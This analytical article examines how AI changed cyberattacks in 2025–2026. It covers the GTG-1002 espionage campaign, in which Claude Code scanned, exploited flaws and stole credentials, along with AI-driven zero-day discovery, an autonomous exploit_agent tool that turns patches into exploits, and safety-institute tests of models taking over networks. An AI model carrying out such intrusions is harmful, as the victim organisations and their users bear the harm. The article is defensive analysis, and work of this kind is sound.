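The most serious case was an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted and reported in November 2025. The company calls the attacker GTG-1002 and gave it the maximum score of 100. The operators connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to open-source hacking tools and let it run much of the operation. The agent scanned for exposed services and exploited a flaw in a public web server, which let it send commands into the victim's internal cloud systems. There it collected keys and access tokens, used them to reach more machines, and prepared tens of thousands of records for theft. People set the goals and directed the final download. The attacker compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

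GTG-1002 used 30 ATT&CK techniques, and dozens of medium-risk users each used about as many. It stood out because an agent carried out one step after another with little human help. A chart of initial access vectors captures AI's contribution to such an intrusion poorly. Verizon would record it as one exploited vulnerability, although the agent also did the scanning, stole the credentials and chose where to go next.

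All of this evidence comes from people Anthropic caught, so it leaves out attackers who used another company's model, ran an openly available model privately, or disguised their work well enough. Anthropic also chose the 832 accounts because it knew enough about them to classify their techniques, so they may not be typical even of the users it banned. The share of riskier accounts rose, but that is not a measure of how many attackers use AI, and those who asked for an exploit may not have succeeded in breaking in. Both companies anonymise their data, so outsiders cannot work out how many of the 793 users, if any, caused one of Verizon's 22,000 breaches.

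## Since April 2026: AI finds flaws in bulk, and what reached victims

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a joint effort with Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and others to secure widely used software. Anthropic reported that within weeks the model had found thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, across every major operating system and web browser. Its Frontier Red Team blog added that the model could also exploit zero-days in all those systems when a user directed it to, and that over 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched.

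One of the finds was a mistake in the networking code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers review its code unusually closely. Provos (2026), in *The day after the zero-days*, recalls writing the faulty code in 1998. The mistake lets an attacker crash the system, and it went unnoticed for 27 years.

In *Anthropic, Mythos, and the Dark Reality No One Is Talking About*, Brian Martin, again writing as Jericho (2026), was not impressed by Anthropic's "thousands" of flaws. Anthropic had extrapolated from only 198 reports that its contractors checked by hand, and they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Several of the flaws Anthropic showcased were hard to exploit or only crashed a machine. Martin did think it impressive, if true, that the model had combined two, three or four flaws to take full control of a Linux system.

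Mozilla, which makes Firefox, soon gave the claims some outside support. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, quotes Mozilla's announcement that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had found 22 in Firefox.

### How many of these flaws attackers used

If a larger supply of flaws made attackers more successful, some of the flaws AI found should turn up in real attacks. To look for them in the first half of 2026, Garrity combined his own list of Anthropic's disclosures with a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, which tracks flaws found with AI. He then checked the combined list against VulnCheck's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV). Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws, or 1.3%, close to the 1.4% he gives for all vulnerabilities.

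The results for Glasswing were smaller still. Anthropic said in May that Claude had made 23,019 findings. Garrity could link 126 of them to published CVEs, and attackers had used one of those. He concluded that people had overhyped AI discovery, that its impact was "real but modest", and that for now it probably helps defenders more than attackers. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reported in its headline that the threat level had not changed.

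The 1.3% and 1.4% are close partly because of how Garrity calculated them. To get the 1.4%, he divided the number of flaws newly seen in attacks, including some that were years old, by the number of CVEs published in the same six months. That implies about 35,000 new CVEs, of which attackers used only about 200, or roughly 0.6%, within 31 days of publication. Most of the AI-found flaws were probably recent too, so 0.6% may be the fairer comparison, although some of them had been public for longer than 31 days. By that measure, attackers used AI-found flaws about twice as often as other new ones. Fourteen cases are too few to be confident of this, because the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%.

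Any difference between AI-found flaws and others could also come from which software researchers choose to target. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that half of the flaws Google identified as probably found by AI let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google thought this was largely because researchers pointed their agents at critical software.

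The Glasswing figure is even less informative about danger. Over 99% of the findings had no published CVE that Garrity could match to an attack. Some were presumably waiting for a patch, and others may have been duplicates or false alarms. More than 150 had passed the deadline in Anthropic's disclosure policy, yet the company had not updated its public list since launching it. Software makers also fix flaws without giving each one a CVE. Garrity could trace 126 CVEs to the whole project, but Firefox 150 alone fixed more than twice that many flaws found by Mythos.

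The larger problem is that Garrity's list contains flaws that honest people found and reported. A criminal who finds a flaw with AI does not disclose that, and investigators would record the attack as an ordinary zero-day. The count is therefore good evidence that the surge in reported flaws had not yet caused a surge in attacks on them, but it is very weak evidence of how many flaws attackers were finding for themselves.

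### From a patch to an attack

A flaw that an honest researcher finds can still hurt people after the software's maker fixes it. This happened in February 2026 with BeyondTrust's remote-access software, which support staff use to control other people's computers. An AI agent from the company Hacktron autonomously found a flaw that let outsiders run commands without logging in. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups within seven days. Some stole data, and others installed further malware or cryptocurrency miners.

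Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published in September, used this case. Monthly vulnerability disclosures more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers had exploited 141 distinct flaws by the end of August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. According to Mascellino, exploited flaws rose from 10.5 a month to 18, and zero-days rose from 8 a month to 11.

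Subtracting the zero-days leaves about 2.5 known flaws a month in 2025 and about 7 in 2026, so known flaws account for about 60% of the increase. The rise in zero-days came mostly from August, when Google counted 22. The average over the previous seven months was nine or ten, barely above the 2025 level. One month is too little data to tell whether August was a fluke or the start of a larger change.

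Google's analysts said attackers may have found it easier to have AI study patches and published exploits than to look for new zero-days. They did not measure how many of the exploits involved AI. The number of exploits would probably have risen somewhat even if attackers had not used AI, since they had twice as many new flaws to choose from.

Other counts show less growth. VulnCheck added only 10% more exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months. Rapid7 (2026) found that newly exploited flaws held steady at about 40 in the second quarter, even though the number of severe CVEs had doubled in a year to 8,539. Those counts stop in June, while Google's includes July and August, so a summer rise in exploitation may explain part of the difference. Google also tracks far fewer exploited flaws than VulnCheck does. Attackers also kept using older flaws. Cisco Talos (2026)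 found at mid-year that 46% of the flaws they were actively exploiting had CVE numbers from 2025 or earlier.

In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that Google analysts had found an exposed server running a tool called exploit_agent. The tool watches for patches to popular web applications, drafts an exploit when it identifies a likely flaw, and launches it without human intervention. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, notes that two months earlier Google had seen no fully autonomous attacks of this kind.

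The server also held data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. It is unclear how much of the data exploit_agent helped steal, because the server also held tools for guessing passwords and a comment in the settings described the agent as a pilot. Still, a criminal operation was doing what researchers had only tested in 2024 and 2025.

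Attacks on PaperCut, which makes printer management software, give a better idea of the possible scale. Attackers were already using two of its flaws as zero-days in late August. Within a day of the flaws becoming public, security researchers had used language models to build working exploits. According to Riley, a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations began four days after disclosure. The security company GreyNoise believes the attackers built their exploits with AI. In one case they gained administrator control of the victim's whole network within minutes. Verizon's median time to fix a known exploited flaw is 43 days, which is too slow to stop a campaign that starts on day four.

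Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that defenders now also have to sort through large numbers of language-model-written exploits that do not work. Google said that the attackers' new tools are noisy and so easier to detect, and that intruders were still using stolen credentials and unpatched systems, but faster and against more targets. This is close to the sceptics' account of how break-ins happen, but it does not support their conclusion that little will change.

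An attacker may need even less information than a patch provides. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist, helps maintain the programming language OCaml. A flaw in an OCaml library for web servers could expose private files. According to a timeline from CIRCL (2026), Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, the developers received a report of the flaw on 11 August 2026, posted a fix for public review on 14 August and released it on 20 August.

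Willison (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, reports Madhavapeddy's account that a website was receiving attempts to exploit the flaw about ten minutes after the developers shared the fix. Madhavapeddy then found that his own AI agents could work out the exploit from only a rough description of the problem. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes Madhavapeddy's conclusion that open-source projects will have to change how they respond to security problems.

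The ten minutes are weaker evidence than the experiment, because automated scanners routinely try this type of attack on websites and the timing may have been a coincidence. Nobody reported a successful break-in either. But for the six days between the public fix and the release, users had no finished update to install. Open-source developers normally discuss fixes in public, so patching faster cannot protect users from attackers whose AI needs only a hint.

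### A new flaw and an old password

In May 2026 Google announced the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source, web-based system administration tool. According to Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, the attacker planned to use it widely, and Google may have prevented this by finding it first. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that the criminals made errors that probably hindered them, and that the tool's maker has issued a patch.

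Google was highly confident that AI had helped find the flaw and build the exploit. Its published reasons mostly concern how the code was written: textbook formatting, lengthy explanations and an invented severity score. These features are good evidence that a language model wrote the exploit but weaker evidence that one found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code. TechRadar's *This is the tip of the iceberg* gives a further reason to think AI found the flaw. The developers had built in an exception that trusted something it should not have, and language models are better than older scanning tools at noticing such mistakes in a program's logic.

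The case also exposes a weakness in the argument of practitioners, who tend to treat new flaws and stolen passwords as alternatives. The flaw let attackers skip the second proof of identity but not the first, so they presumably still needed working passwords. Stolen passwords are cheap and plentiful, and the usual defence is to require a second proof at login. Accounts without that protection were the most common starting point in Rapid7's data. A flaw like this one would leave organisations that had followed this advice as exposed as those that had not. A new flaw of this kind would therefore be more useful to criminals who already have many stolen passwords.

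### Targets with few known weaknesses

New flaws should matter most at organisations that patch quickly and protect their logins, because intruders have fewer ordinary ways in. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on a relevant test, in which Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The network was small and weakly defended, however. According to the results Jericho quotes, the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and the institute estimated that a human would need about 20 hours.

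By December the institute had results from a much harder one. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models took over a hardened network, unaided, in every run they completed. The institute had not planted a way to break in, and the models did original security research to make progress. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

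The conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. A good security team might notice such an intrusion and stop it. But the test shows that keeping a network free of known weaknesses is no longer enough to stop the best models if nobody is watching. Unlike most criminals, spies who want to break into a particular ministry or telephone company can't switch to an easier victim.

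OpenAI and Anthropic can refuse dangerous requests and ban the people who make them, but these controls do not work on open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run privately. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) that such models trailed the best closed ones by six to seven months. If that gap applies to this kind of work, open-weight models should have reached Mythos Preview's level in October or November 2026, and could match the December results around mid-2027. These dates are rough because an average gap across tests may not hold for the hardest tasks.

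Provos thinks waiting for the gap to close is already a mistake. He found his old OpenBSD bug again using the open-weight model GLM 5.1 and a program that takes the model through fixed stages of investigation and makes it check its conclusions. An audit costs tens to low hundreds of dollars. The OpenBSD result alone is weak evidence, because finding a bug is much easier to arrange after Anthropic has announced it. But Provos says GLM 5.1 also searched a widely used software library for flaws without human guidance, and he advises defenders to assume that any determined attacker can do the same.

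### Who gains from cheap discovery

Mozilla expects defenders to win. It argues that attackers benefit when people can find flaws that machines cannot, because an attacker can spend months looking for one flaw while the software's maker has to find them all. If a machine can find everything a skilled person can, the maker can run it first and remove the attacker's advantage. In its work with Mythos Preview, Mozilla found no kind of flaw that people could find but the model couldn't.

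This is most convincing for a product like Firefox, which has a capable security team and normally updates itself. A small volunteer project may have neither the money to search its code nor the time to fix what it finds. Business software often stays unpatched until the customer tests and installs each update. Provos says that anyone can find more flaws by paying for more computing, but that this spending does not get patches installed. Martin thinks that even a 25% increase in disclosures would do organisations as much harm as good, since they cannot keep up with the patches they already receive.

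The disagreement depends partly on how likely attackers are to find a flaw themselves, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a product has a hidden flaw. If attackers find it first, they will break into 200 organisations. If an honest researcher finds it first and the maker issues a patch, there is a 40% chance that attackers will work backwards from the patch to build an exploit and break into 50 organisations that have not installed it. On average, finding and patching the flaw leads to 20 break-ins. Leaving it hidden also leads to an average of 20 if there is a 10% chance that attackers will find it themselves. If that chance is higher than 10%, defenders are better off finding and patching the flaw.

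AI makes attackers more likely to find the flaw if nobody fixes it, which is a reason for defenders to look first. But it also makes attackers more likely to use the patch to attack organisations that haven't installed it. If that second chance doubles to 80%, a defender's discovery helps only if attackers had more than a 20% chance of finding the flaw on their own. Faster patching can offset this. If only 25 organisations are still exposed when the exploit arrives, the threshold falls back to 10%. Nobody has good figures for these chances, and they surely differ a great deal between a browser and a printer server.

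The US government has responded to the shorter window. Garrity reports that a 2026 CISA directive recommends fixing the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days, depending on whether attackers are already using them, whether the attack can be automated and whether the system faces the internet. A three-day fix would have been just in time for the PaperCut campaign that began on the fourth day, but it would not have helped organisations that attackers had already broken into by exploiting the same flaws as zero-days.

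Provos argues that defenders should limit what an intruder can do after finding any flaw, because they cannot win by patching faster. He recommends hardware keys for logging in, blocking servers from contacting the internet unless they need to, and allowing only approved programs to run. He estimates from his own analysis of public breach reports that these three measures together would have hindered about 65% of the incidents. The estimate depends on his judgement of what would have happened in each case, and he has built much of his recent work around this approach. The measures are old, but many organisations have avoided them because they were expensive and disruptive to introduce. Provos thinks AI now makes them affordable, since one engineer using it can do most of the work that used to take a team.
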